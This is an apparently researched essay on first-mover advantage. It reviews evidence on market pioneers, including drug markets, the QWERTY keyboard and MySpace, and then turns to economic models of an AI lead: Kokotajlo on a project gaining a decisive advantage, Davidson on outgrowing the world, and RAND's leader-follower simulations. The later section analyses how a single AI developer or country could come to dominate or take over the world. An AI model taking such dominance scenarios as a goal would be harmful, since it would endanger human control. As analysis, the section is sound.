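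Robinson and colleagues reported almost the opposite in their 1994 survey, where pioneers generally earned lower profits for the first four years and higher profits afterwards. The two sets of findings match only for the middle years. One possible reason for the difference is that Boulding and Christen took into account that companies choose when to enter, and that better companies may choose to go first.

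It isn't clear that pioneers are better companies in general. In *Are Market Pioneers Intrinsically Stronger than Later Entrants?*, Robinson, Fornell and Sullivan (1992) compared the skills and resources companies started with and concluded that pioneers had different ones from later entrants, but not better ones. Pioneers may still have had the skills that suited their particular market at the time.

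Robinson and Fornell's data show how hard it is to separate the effect of being first from the effect of selling better products. When they controlled for product quality, price, advertising and several other factors, the effect of being a pioneer on market share became slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pioneers may have had larger shares only because they sold better products. But being first may also have given them the time and money to make those products better, in which case controlling for quality removed part of the pioneers' advantage from the estimate.

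### Digital markets

Lists of successful companies are weak evidence of how often pioneers stay ahead, because they leave out the companies that failed. People who doubt that pioneers have an advantage often cite Google, Microsoft and Facebook, which all followed earlier companies, while those who believe in it can cite Amazon, which Lieberman and Montgomery describe as the pioneer of internet retailing.

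Many digital products gain value with each new user, as in Arthur's model. *First in, First out* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2004) tested whether this effect protects pioneers, using a sample of 45 office products and consumer durables. Pioneers generally survived for a shorter time when the effect was stronger. For more radical or technologically intense products, however, a stronger effect went with longer survival, and larger pioneers also benefited more. Many digital products are technologically intense, so the study offers some support for the idea that digital pioneers do better, but its sample also included products with little connection to software.

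A later study of mobile networks in Europe found that early advantages can disappear when the technology changes. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the pioneers of second-generation networks had larger market shares and higher profits, but lost these advantages when third-generation networks arrived.

Pioneers also face competitors sooner than they used to. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average wait for a competitor fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. This matters because a brand's advantage seems to grow with its time on the market. *Investigating the Relationship Between Time in Market and Pioneering Advantage*, a 1994 study that reanalysed the data of Urban and colleagues, argues that customers need time to learn about a brand and form a preference for it.

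### The odds for a pioneer

Golder and Tellis's figure of 11% is consistent with other findings. In *First Mover or Follower Advantage in a Dynamic Market*, Abel examined 52 consumer and industrial categories and found that 7.7% of first entrants still led, with an average share of 4.3%, while early followers did best. In an excerpt from a later book published by MarketingProfs, Tellis and Golder again report that pioneers mostly fail and rarely become lasting leaders.

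A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that the first company to sell a new kind of product has about a one in ten chance of leading the market decades later. This estimate is rough, because four leaders among 36 pioneers would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 26%, even if the categories had been a random sample. The critics' count suggests a chance of about one in three for the first company to sell on a competitive scale. Both figures come from products that became established, so the odds are worse for a company whose product may never find a market.

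A pioneer's one-in-ten chance of leading may be as good as any other company's. Golder and Tellis studied about ten brands per category. If those were the only competitors and order of entry made no difference, each pioneer would have had a 10% chance of leading and an expected market share of 10%, almost exactly what they found. There were probably more than ten competitors, since small companies that failed quickly are the hardest to trace, so the pioneer's chance may have been somewhat better than average. That would fit Robinson and Min's finding that pioneers survive at least as well as early followers. A pioneer can have a better chance of winning than any other single company and still be much more likely to lose than win, because it has to stay ahead of every company that enters after it.

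## What lets a market pioneer keep its lead or lose it

A pioneer can stay ahead of later entrants only if something stops them from copying its product, reaching its customers or selling something better. Lieberman and Montgomery described three such barriers in *First Movers Advantages* (1988): technological leads, control of scarce assets and the cost of switching brands. They later added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. They advise being suspicious of any claim about a first-mover advantage that doesn't name a mechanism that could produce it.

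### How a pioneer can hold its position

A technological lead lasts if the pioneer can keep its knowledge from rivals or keep learning faster than they do. Samsung learned faster in memory chips, which manufacturers replace every few years with a generation that stores more data. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, Samsung first built up its technical skills at great expense, then brought out each new generation before its competitors. It had few rivals at the start of each generation, so it could charge high prices, and it invested the profits in bringing out the next one early. But Samsung had entered the business in 1983, more than a decade after Intel, so it owed its position to a series of short head starts rather than to being first in the market.

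Control of a scarce asset best protects a pioneer's lead when there is room for only one company. Walmart built much of its early business in small American towns that could support only one large discount store. Once Walmart had opened there, a competitor would have had to share sales that were too low for two stores. Walmart was often the first discount chain in these towns, though it was not the first in America.

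Lieberman and Montgomery also count a place in customers' minds as a scarce asset, potentially the most important one. They cite a study of discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, in which the early chains kept an advantage even though the stores were essentially alike. Familiarity may also help explain why the first money market funds had an average market share of 29.2%, compared with 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third, even though this type of investment is easy to copy. However, Lieberman and Montgomery report that the order of entry generally affects performance less than price and advertising do, so a follower with enough money can often overcome this kind of advantage.

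Switching costs include anything a customer loses by changing supplier, such as money spent on training staff or points in an airline's loyalty scheme. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) cites evidence from European mobile networks that these costs explain part of the link between entering early and performing well. In 1999, profits before interest, tax and depreciation averaged 37% of sales for the first operators in 19 European countries, compared with 4% for followers.

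Switching costs help a company keep its customers but do not attract people who have never bought the product. Suppose a pioneer starts with all the customers in a market and never loses one, but wins only a quarter of new customers. After three years, its share will be 34% if the market doubles every year, but 81% if the market grows by 10% a year.

Much also depends on the pioneer's abilities. *Entry Timing Strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) describes a study of hard-disk manufacturers in which entering early helped only companies with strong technology. Pioneers with weak technology survived less often than other companies, even late entrants. In the American television industry, companies that had previously made radios survived more often than newcomers, and the larger and more experienced companies entered earlier and dominated throughout.

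### What followers gain by waiting

*First Movers Advantages* also lists four benefits of entering later. Followers can use knowledge that the pioneer paid for, wait until it is clearer what customers want, and enter with a newer technology. They may also face a pioneer that is slow to change.

Copying an invention often costs much less than developing it. Lieberman and Montgomery cite the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent. Imitators duplicated 60% of patented innovations within four years. They learn from staff who change jobs, published research, factory tours and products they take apart. In a study of 39 chemical industries, Lieberman found that followers could enter late, even though experience greatly reduced production costs, because knowledge of the manufacturing process had spread.

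This diffusion seems to have become easier. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, estimated that the average time before a competitor entered a pioneer's market fell about tenfold between the start of the twentieth century and 1967–86, or by half about every 23 years. They attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between companies, which reduced the pioneer's cost advantage. Growing markets also encouraged competitors to enter.

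When competitors arrive sooner, the pioneer has less time to build barriers, and other research that Lieberman and Montgomery cite finds that pioneers gain more market share when competitors take longer to arrive. But Agarwal and Gort measured the wait in calendar years. If companies also became faster at building factories and finding customers, the tenfold fall in the wait is larger than the loss in pioneers' useful head start.

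Waiting can also help a follower avoid expensive mistakes. Companies in a new market often try very different versions of a product until most buyers settle on one, which researchers call the dominant design. Fosfuri and colleagues describe a study in which companies that entered during the three years before a dominant design emerged were more likely to survive, though it is hard to know when that period has begun.

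A pioneer may also have to wait for other companies to improve the products its own depends on. The machines that print circuits on computer chips, for example, need patterned masks and light-sensitive coatings from other firms. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study in which companies that were first with a new generation of these machines did badly if the masks and coatings still had technical problems.

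A later change in technology or customer needs can remove the pioneer's advantage altogether. Docutel pioneered the cash machine but lost its position when banks began to need computer systems that could transfer funds electronically. Polaroid, the leader in instant cameras, missed the move to digital photography despite investing in it early. An established company has more to lose from such a change than a newcomer does. It may hesitate to sell a new product that would take customers from its old one, and its factories and staff may suit only the old technology.

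### Better technology and differences in taste

How much better a follower's product must be depends partly on how much buyers' tastes differ. Suppose buyers' preferred sweetness for a soft drink is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The pioneer's drink has a sweetness of 5, and a follower sells one with a sweetness of 7 at the same price. Each buyer loses one point of satisfaction for every unit between a drink's sweetness and their ideal. The pioneer attracts everyone who prefers a sweetness below 6, or 60% of the market.

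If the follower improves its drink in a way that is worth one extra point to every buyer, the pioneer still keeps 55% of the market. But if buyers care less about sweetness and lose only a quarter of a point per unit, the same improvement wins the follower the whole market.

Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002), in *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, modeled this trade-off mathematically. In their model, the pioneer can take the best position among buyers with different tastes, but later entrants can use newer technology to make better products at lower cost, an advantage they call a vintage effect.

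They then tested the model on 36 product categories. Where vintage effects were large, pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often. In 12 of the categories, the researchers also measured how much buyers valued variety and quality. Pioneers did better where variety mattered more and worse where quality mattered more. The results were similar for how long pioneers had led their markets.

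Twelve categories are too few to show much about how important variety is, but the result for vintage effects draws on three times as many. That result also fits Golder and Tellis's finding that pioneers failed more often in durable goods, where technology changes faster. However, Golder worked on both studies, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

### How a better drug overtook the first one

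*Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) examined in more detail how a better product overtakes a pioneer. It used monthly American sales of 13 prescription drugs in two categories during the 1970s and 1980s, starting when the pioneer went on sale. The drugs mainly treated chronic illnesses. To measure how innovative each drug was, the study used 32 doctors' ratings of its effectiveness, side effects, dosage and range of uses.

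In each category, doctors rated only the second drug to arrive as clearly more innovative than the pioneer. It entered after 71 months in category A and 37 months in category B. Doctors considered the nine later drugs either no better than the pioneer or worse.

| Drug | Prescriptions in final month, A | Prescriptions in final month, B | Monthly marketing, A | Monthly marketing, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
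| Pioneer | 988,000 | 832,000 | $1.2 million | $1.7 million |
| Innovative follower | 1,722,000 | 1,539,000 | $2.2 million | $1.5 million |
| Other followers (average) | 227,000 | 268,000 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |

Marketing alone does not explain the innovative followers' success, since the one in category B spent less than the pioneer and still sold 85% more by the end. Shankar and colleagues estimated that, in both categories, people who had tried the innovative follower's drug had a repeat prescription rate about a third higher than those who had tried the pioneer's. They also estimated that the follower had more potential triers than the pioneer, by 11% in category A and 54% in category B, although only the difference in category B was clearly significant.

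As the innovative follower's sales grew, the pioneer grew more slowly and its marketing became less effective. Growth in the pioneer's sales had no clear effect on the innovative follower. The other followers did not slow the pioneer's growth or weaken its marketing, and doctors prescribed them again at a lower rate. The pioneers therefore had an advantage over imitators, but it did not protect them from a better drug.

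Doctors rarely switched a patient's drug, because switching could interrupt treatment or cause a bad reaction. This reluctance to switch may explain why the pioneers lost their lead but kept most of their sales. In category A, the pioneer's sales in the final month were close to its monthly average over the 13 years. The innovative follower seems to have overtaken it mainly by winning new patients.

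Shankar and colleagues also estimated how long a follower could wait and still have the same potential market as the pioneer. A drug that doctors rated 2% more innovative could arrive 38 months later, and one rated 15% more innovative could arrive 118 months later. Each additional 1% made up for about six months of delay. The estimate comes from a regression on only 13 drugs, and the doctors' ratings don't measure how many more patients recovered.

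The researchers chose these two categories because a follower had overtaken the pioneer in each, so their results show how this can happen but not how often it does. Both innovative followers also entered well before the other followers, which makes it harder to separate the effect of a better drug from that of earlier entry.

### The pace of technology and market growth

The management researchers Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argue that a pioneer's prospects depend on how quickly the technology and the market change. Lieberman and Montgomery illustrate the idea with four products. The technology and market for Scotch tape both changed slowly, which gave its pioneer a good chance of a lasting lead. The market for sewing machines grew quickly while the technology changed slowly, so a pioneer could do well if it had enough factories and shops to serve the new customers. Rapid technological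 change made a lasting lead unlikely in digital cameras, where the market developed more slowly, and in personal computers, where the market also grew quickly.

In their summary of the theory, Fosfuri and colleagues, who include Suarez and Lanzolla, write that fast market growth tends to weaken an early entrant's advantage. But the sewing machine example suggests that fast growth can help a pioneer with enough resources.

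Evidence from mobile networks may explain part of this difference. Gomez and colleagues followed 65 operators from 1998 to 2008, as the average number of mobile subscriptions rose from about 30 to just over 100 per 100 people. Faster market growth reduced pioneers' advantage in market share but had no clear effect on their advantage in profitability. A pioneer can lose market share and still make more money if it sells to many more people.

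The arrival of third-generation (3G) technology had a larger effect on profitability, reducing the pioneer's profit-margin advantage from 4.4 to 1.6 percentage points in the researchers' model. These single-period figures exclude whatever carried over from the previous period, so the total gap was considerably larger.

The effect on market share was smaller and less certain. Gomez and colleagues calculate that the pioneer's advantage fell from 1.39 to 1.27 percentage points, again in a single period. But the 1.27 includes a small gain that the model adds for every operator after 3G arrived. Without that gain, the pioneer's advantage over followers falls to about 0.94 points. In either case, the advantages shrank but did not disappear, although UCLA Anderson Review suggests that they disappeared.

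Pioneers' profit margins rose slightly during the decade, from 37% to 39%, while followers' margins rose from 4% to 28%. Followers were catching up throughout, so they might have continued to do so without 3G. It is also easy to keep a lead in mobile networks, because governments license only a few operators, between two and five in each country in the study. Where entry is easier, a change in technology could hurt pioneers more. Fosfuri and colleagues cite a study of security software, a fast-changing industry, that found no evidence of first-mover advantages.

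### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

Under Arthur's model, a market can settle permanently on an inferior product. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history the economic historian Paul David told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typewriters in the 1870s had metal arms that jammed when neighbouring ones swung up in quick succession, and the QWERTY layout reduced the problem. Later machines didn't need the layout, but by then typists had learned it, so offices bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY too.

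August Dvorak, an educational psychologist, patented a rival layout with a colleague in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s suggesting that typists who switched to Dvorak's layout would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work, but hardly anyone switched. David saw this as a case of small events early in a technology's history committing everyone to a worse standard.

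The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy had measured the two groups of typists in ways that favoured Dvorak's layout, and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in the study. They preferred a 1956 experiment for the US General Services Administration, in which ten typists switching to Dvorak's keyboard trained for four hours a day and took more than 25 days to regain their QWERTY speed. With further training, typists using QWERTY improved more than those using Dvorak's keyboard.

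Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have made money by doing it. In other studies they cited, Dvorak's advantage was generally a few per cent. If Dvorak is 5% faster and takes 100 hours to learn, a typist needs about 2,000 hours of typing, or roughly a year of full-time work, to make up the lost time. An employer whose typists often left might reasonably decide against retraining them.

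Neither the Navy's experiment nor the 1956 one settles which layout is better. Dvorak's supporters have also accused the 1956 experimenter of bias. David later replied that his main point was that history can determine which standard wins, which can be true even if Dvorak's layout is not much better. Both sides accept that QWERTY became the standard early and stayed that way. But there is little good evidence that this has harmed typists much, so QWERTY is a good example of a lasting standard but not of lock-in to a seriously inferior one.

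Most computers now let people switch to Dvorak's layout without buying a new keyboard, yet few do. They would still have to relearn how to type, so the low uptake fits both David's view that people are reluctant to abandon a skill and Liebowitz and Margolis's view that they would gain little by switching.

The success of QWERTY did not give its first manufacturer a lasting lead. Remington introduced the layout to the market, but other companies could use it too, and Underwood became the leading typewriter maker in the early twentieth century. Typists could switch to an Underwood without relearning how to type.

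### When network effects fail to protect the leader

Even a company that controls its own network can lose its lead. MySpace opened in 2003 and was soon the largest social network in the United States. News Corporation bought its parent company in 2005 for $580 million. Facebook overtook MySpace worldwide in 2008, and News Corporation sold MySpace in 2011 for about $35 million.

MySpace is better described as an early leader than as a pioneer, because sites such as SixDegrees and Friendster came before it. Gomez and colleagues, who call it a pioneer, attribute its defeat partly to rapid market growth, which created openings for later entrants. Growth still helps explain the defeat of an early leader, because most of the people who eventually joined a social network had not yet joined one when MySpace was ahead.

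The size of MySpace's lead also mattered less than it seemed. People join a social network mainly to reach those they know, so the total number of users can be a poor measure of its value to any one of them. Facebook began in 2004 as a site for Harvard students and then opened to other universities in turn. A student might find a small network that included most classmates more useful than a huge one that included few. Each university was in effect a separate market, where Facebook could lead while still far behind MySpace overall. Students could also keep their MySpace accounts while they tried Facebook, which made switching easier.

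Network effects can help or hurt a pioneer, depending on which products are compatible. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 2010 study by Wang and colleagues that compared how long pioneers and followers survived. Stronger network effects improved pioneers' chances relative to followers' when new products worked with the previous generation but not with each other, and reduced them when new products worked with each other but not with the previous generation. One likely reason is that when rival products are compatible, a follower's customers also benefit from the pioneer's users.

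Colour television shows why compatibility with the previous generation matters. Black-and-white sets could not receive CBS's early colour broadcasts, and CBS's colour sets could not receive black-and-white programmes. CBS therefore had to build an audience almost from nothing, and its system failed. Colour television became popular only after RCA introduced a compatible system.

According to UCLA Anderson Review, network effects also make going first riskier, because it is hard to predict what people will want from a new kind of platform and hard to change the platform after a mistake.

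### Conditions that help or harm a pioneer

The most consistent finding is that rapid technological change makes it very hard for early entrants to keep an advantage. Fosfuri and colleagues list several studies that found this. Evidence for the other conditions comes from fewer studies, often of a single industry.

| Condition | Usual effect on the pioneer's lead | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Later entrants can use much better technology | Weakens it | 36 product categories; European mobile networks |
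| A follower's product is clearly better | Weakens it | Two categories of prescription drugs |
| Knowledge spreads easily between companies | Shortens it | 46 innovations over a century |
| The market grows quickly | Reduces market share, with no clear effect on profitability | European mobile networks |
| Customers face high switching costs | Strengthens it, especially if the market grows slowly | European mobile networks |
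| There is room for only one supplier | Strengthens it | Individual cases, such as Walmart |
| Buyers value variety more than quality | Strengthens it | 12 product categories |
| The pioneer has strong technology | Strengthens it | Hard-disk manufacturers |
| Network effects are strong, and new products work with the previous generation but not with rivals | Strengthens it | Wang and colleagues' study of survival |
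| Network effects are strong, and new products work with rivals but not with the previous generation | Weakens it | Wang and colleagues' study of survival |

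## Economic models of an AI lead

In most markets, rapid technological change helps followers, because they can enter with something newer than the pioneer's product. AI could be an exception if each model helps its developer build the next one. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress was gradual. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), argued that one country could come to dominate simply by growing faster than all the others. In 2026 the economist Tobias Sytsma published RAND's model of a leader and a follower, which puts such arguments into equations, making their assumptions easier to test.

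### Short leads in fast times

Kokotajlo began with a forecast by Paul Christiano, who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution but to run 10 to 100 times faster. The argument has four steps:

1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.
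2. At that faster pace, a lead of between four months and three years should be worth as much as 30 years was then.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.
4. An AI project could keep such a lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

Kokotajlo's fourth step is that the leader can use everything others publish as well as its own secrets, so it doesn't have to out-invent the rest of the world, which skeptics doubt one project could do. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more, even with gradual progress.

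Kokotajlo himself gave the best reply, which is that the argument confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret discoveries and its rival makes or learns of ten new ones a year. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret discoveries, which is hard if most of the discoveries it relies on are public.

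Faster progress therefore shortens the lead a project has by the same factor as the lead it needs. A 30-year lead at the old pace of ten discoveries a year amounts to 300 discoveries, as does a three-year lead at the new pace of 100 a year. A project with 30 secrets is no closer to dominating the world than before.

Christiano also objected that a project gives up revenue if it keeps its technology to itself, so it can afford less computing power than competitors that sell theirs. He added that a single project is small, while the first step concerns great powers that already controlled much of the world's wealth. AI companies have grown enormously since 2019, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

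Kokotajlo still thinks that one company could gain a decisive advantage if it were doing about 30% of the important research when a rapid acceleration began. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. The argument for a decisive advantage is stronger for a state, or for a company that already dominates its field, than for a project with a few months' lead.

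### Outgrowing everyone else

If two countries' economies both grow at 3% a year and one is eight times as large as the other, it stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, so growth would keep speeding up. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

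In Davidson's illustration, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, Y:

dY/dt = kY²

Suppose the leading country has 60% of world output and initially grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world has 40% and initially grows at 4%. Suppose also that each growth rate rises in proportion to output. The leader's output goes from 1.5 times everyone else's combined to 2.25 times after ten years and six times after fifteen. About eighteen months later, the leader produces 99% of the world's output. Its output would become infinite a few weeks after that, so the model can apply only until growth meets some physical limit.

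Under the same equation, a leader with less than half of world output is at a disadvantage. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. If the United States has 25% of world output and tries to grow on its own, the countries with the other 75% can trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson, drawing an analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution, thinks an American lead in AI could raise the country's share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

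However, no country makes everything it needs, and computer chips depend on specialised suppliers in many countries. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade could cut output everywhere by two thirds. But the leader would still have more than half of the remaining output, and if its economy was doubling at least once a year, it would soon make up the loss.

Davidson finds diffusion a much stronger objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. An AI leader would have trouble preventing rivals from doing the same, since they can train their models on the outputs of its models and take apart its robots. Most of the world's factories and workers would also be in other countries. An American AI company could earn a great deal by showing a German manufacturer how to build better robots, which would then build more robots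 in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. This would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

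Diffusion can also be very slow without anyone trying to stop it. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. But Britain lost its lead over the United States and Germany long ago. A country that wants to dominate the world has to stay ahead of its most capable rival, and the gap between Britain and Mali is weak evidence that it could.

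Even a temporary economic lead could have permanent effects. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson suggests that a country with 90% of world output might claim most of the rest by being the first to build on a large scale in space. Others could later copy its technology, but the resources would already be taken, as in niche preemption. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of these resources, especially if others saw what it was trying to do.

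Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, and thinks this unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson expects a doubling time closer to a year soon after AI reaches human level, but a company whose AI had already improved itself far beyond that level might double its capital much faster.

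### The RAND model

RAND's model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, x, measures how good their AI systems are. The deployment gap, z, measures how widely each economy uses them, and the hardware gap, h, measures the chips, data centres and energy available to run them. All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about 100 times as much.

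During the head start, the leader gains a fixed amount in each of the three every year. This advantage then fades, and what happens next depends on how the gaps affect one another:

dx/dt = λx x + β z

dz/dt = ρ x + λz z

dh/dt = λh h + μ y

Here y is the income gap. If investors quickly supply capital to the more productive economy, y equals x + z. If capital adjusts slowly, income takes longer to reflect the leader's advantages.

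When the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run (z > h), a further term slows deployment in proportion to the shortage, with strength τ. The leader then learns only from the systems it can run, so h replaces z in the first equation and in the income gap.

| Term | What it measures | Range Sytsma used | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology gap closes by itself (negative) or widens by itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Obsolescence of past research; forecasts of automated AI research |
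| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| β | How much the leader learns from deploying AI | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current spending up to wartime mobilisation |
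| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage slows deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

A lead can reinforce itself in three ways. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up AI research by more than diffusion helps the follower. Sytsma treats this case as an intelligence explosion. If λx is negative, the lead can still grow through a "development flywheel", in which deployment produces data that improves the technology, and better technology leads to more deployment. The leader can also spend its extra income on hardware, which allows more deployment, more learning and more income. In that case, a shortage of chips protects the leader, because it can afford to expand its supply faster than the follower can.

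The flywheel works only if it is stronger than diffusion. Suppose hardware is plentiful and λx and λz are both negative. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|, the size at which the follower catches up as fast as better technology pushes the leader ahead. A deployment gap of that size can sustain a technology gap of β/|λx| times as much. If the final figure is greater than 1, each trip around the loop adds to the lead. The lead therefore grows when

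βρ > λx λz

When hardware limits deployment, the leader's investment takes the place of ρ, and the condition becomes

βμ > λx (λh + μ)

### Three leads with different futures

Sytsma chose sets of parameter values to represent different views about AI. In the "flywheel" case, learning and adoption are very strong (β and ρ are both 0.9), although every gap tends to close at 20% a year. The "scaling wall" case has weak feedback and faster diffusion. The "stable gap" case falls between them.

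The table compares the two sides of each condition and shows how long the gaps take to double or halve in the long run, with fast capital. The gaps are logarithms, so one doubling turns a twofold lead into a fourfold lead, and a second makes it sixteenfold.

| Case | Hardware plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: doubles every year | 0.09 against 0.02: doubles every 4.5 years |
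| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: halves every 4 years | 0.0005 against 0.06: halves every 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: doubles every 5 years | 0.01 against 0.015: halves every 32 years |

With these values, hardware eventually limits deployment in all three cases. The flywheel then slows but still widens the lead. In the scaling-wall case, the follower effectively catches up within a couple of decades.

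The gap is nearly stable only because hardware is limited. If chips and energy were plentiful, the lead would grow. With the limit, it shrinks so slowly that more than half would remain after RAND's 20-year horizon. Someone could easily mistake this temporary lead for a permanent one, as they could with a resident species that a slightly stronger newcomer takes centuries to replace. A government could make the lead grow by relieving the leader's chip shortage, without giving the leader any new technology.

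With an intelligence explosion, the lead can grow even when the other terms are much smaller. In Sytsma's example, it grows with λx, β and ρ all at only 0.1.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each value at random from its range. The runs included head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow capital. Sytsma counted an outcome as extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If they start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio.

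| Head start | Lead shrinks, fast capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | Lead shrinks, slow capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The lead shrank in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start was. But a longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common. With fast capital, the share of runs with such a gap rose from 45.8% for a three-month head start to 62.0% for a two-year one.

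In the remaining runs, the conditions for a growing lead held but the gap did not reach a hundredfold. RAND also counts these runs as decisive economic advantage, although the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years, which few people would call dominance.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 (96%) of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Investment in hardware drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove only two, because fast deployment usually ran short of hardware. Sytsma's summary for RAND gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest run took about three years.

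Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent this outcome by acting once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research. A weaker policy, "ecosystem containment", limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries through technical standards and purchasing rules.

| Policy (strong version) | Prevented a 100-fold gap, with an intelligence explosion | Prevented a 100-fold gap, without one |
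|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

If there was an intelligence explosion, strong denial usually only delayed the hundredfold gap, by a little over a year on average. Denial prevented the gap about a quarter of the time when the follower started much earlier.

These figures depend heavily on how effective Sytsma assumed each policy would be. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while an intelligence explosion can raise it as high as 0.50. A policy that closed most of the leader's data centres would presumably lower λx more, but a follower with a fifth of the leader's income probably could not impose it.

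### Why the percentages are not probabilities

RAND's simulation drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. A positive λx, which occurs in 62.5% of draws, makes the technology gap self-reinforcing by itself. With the ranges RAND used, the lead must grow in all of those draws, so it could have shrunk in at most 37.5% of runs.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs must have had a positive λx, and 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap. Only 5% of the other roughly 1,500 did. If the rest of the model is right, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that λx is positive, meaning that AI progress will be self-reinforcing, should expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time, and someone who puts that chance at 90% should expect one about 70% of the time. The simulations don't resolve the most important disagreement, which is how likely self-reinforcing progress is. Sytsma presents the results as a study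 of the model's behaviour rather than as a forecast.

The upper limit of 0.50 has its own problem. Sytsma begins with software progress equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, which is 1.4 a year as a logarithm. Automated research might make this progress four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of the improvement counts towards the quality of the technology and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives diffusion:

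0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

This is how much the technology gap would widen each year. But the model multiplies λx by the gap, so the leader gains 0.5 a year only when it is already 2.7 times as good as the follower, and twice as much when it is 7.4 times as good. A leader that always researched four times as fast would widen the gap by the same amount every year, so the calculation doesn't justify a value of λx this high.

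*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how better AI leads to better algorithms, which lead to better AI. In the model, progress accelerates without more staff or computing power only if a 1% improvement in algorithms makes the next improvements arrive more than 1% faster. The paper estimates that this requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. It puts the actual figure since the arrival of coding agents at around 9%, below that threshold.

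If that is right, being ahead does not yet make a developer improve at an ever faster rate, and λx should be negative even before anyone copies the leader. However, Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate rough, report that the effect has been getting stronger, and don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. A shortage of chips or data could also weaken the effect later, whereas the RAND model holds λx constant for 20 years.

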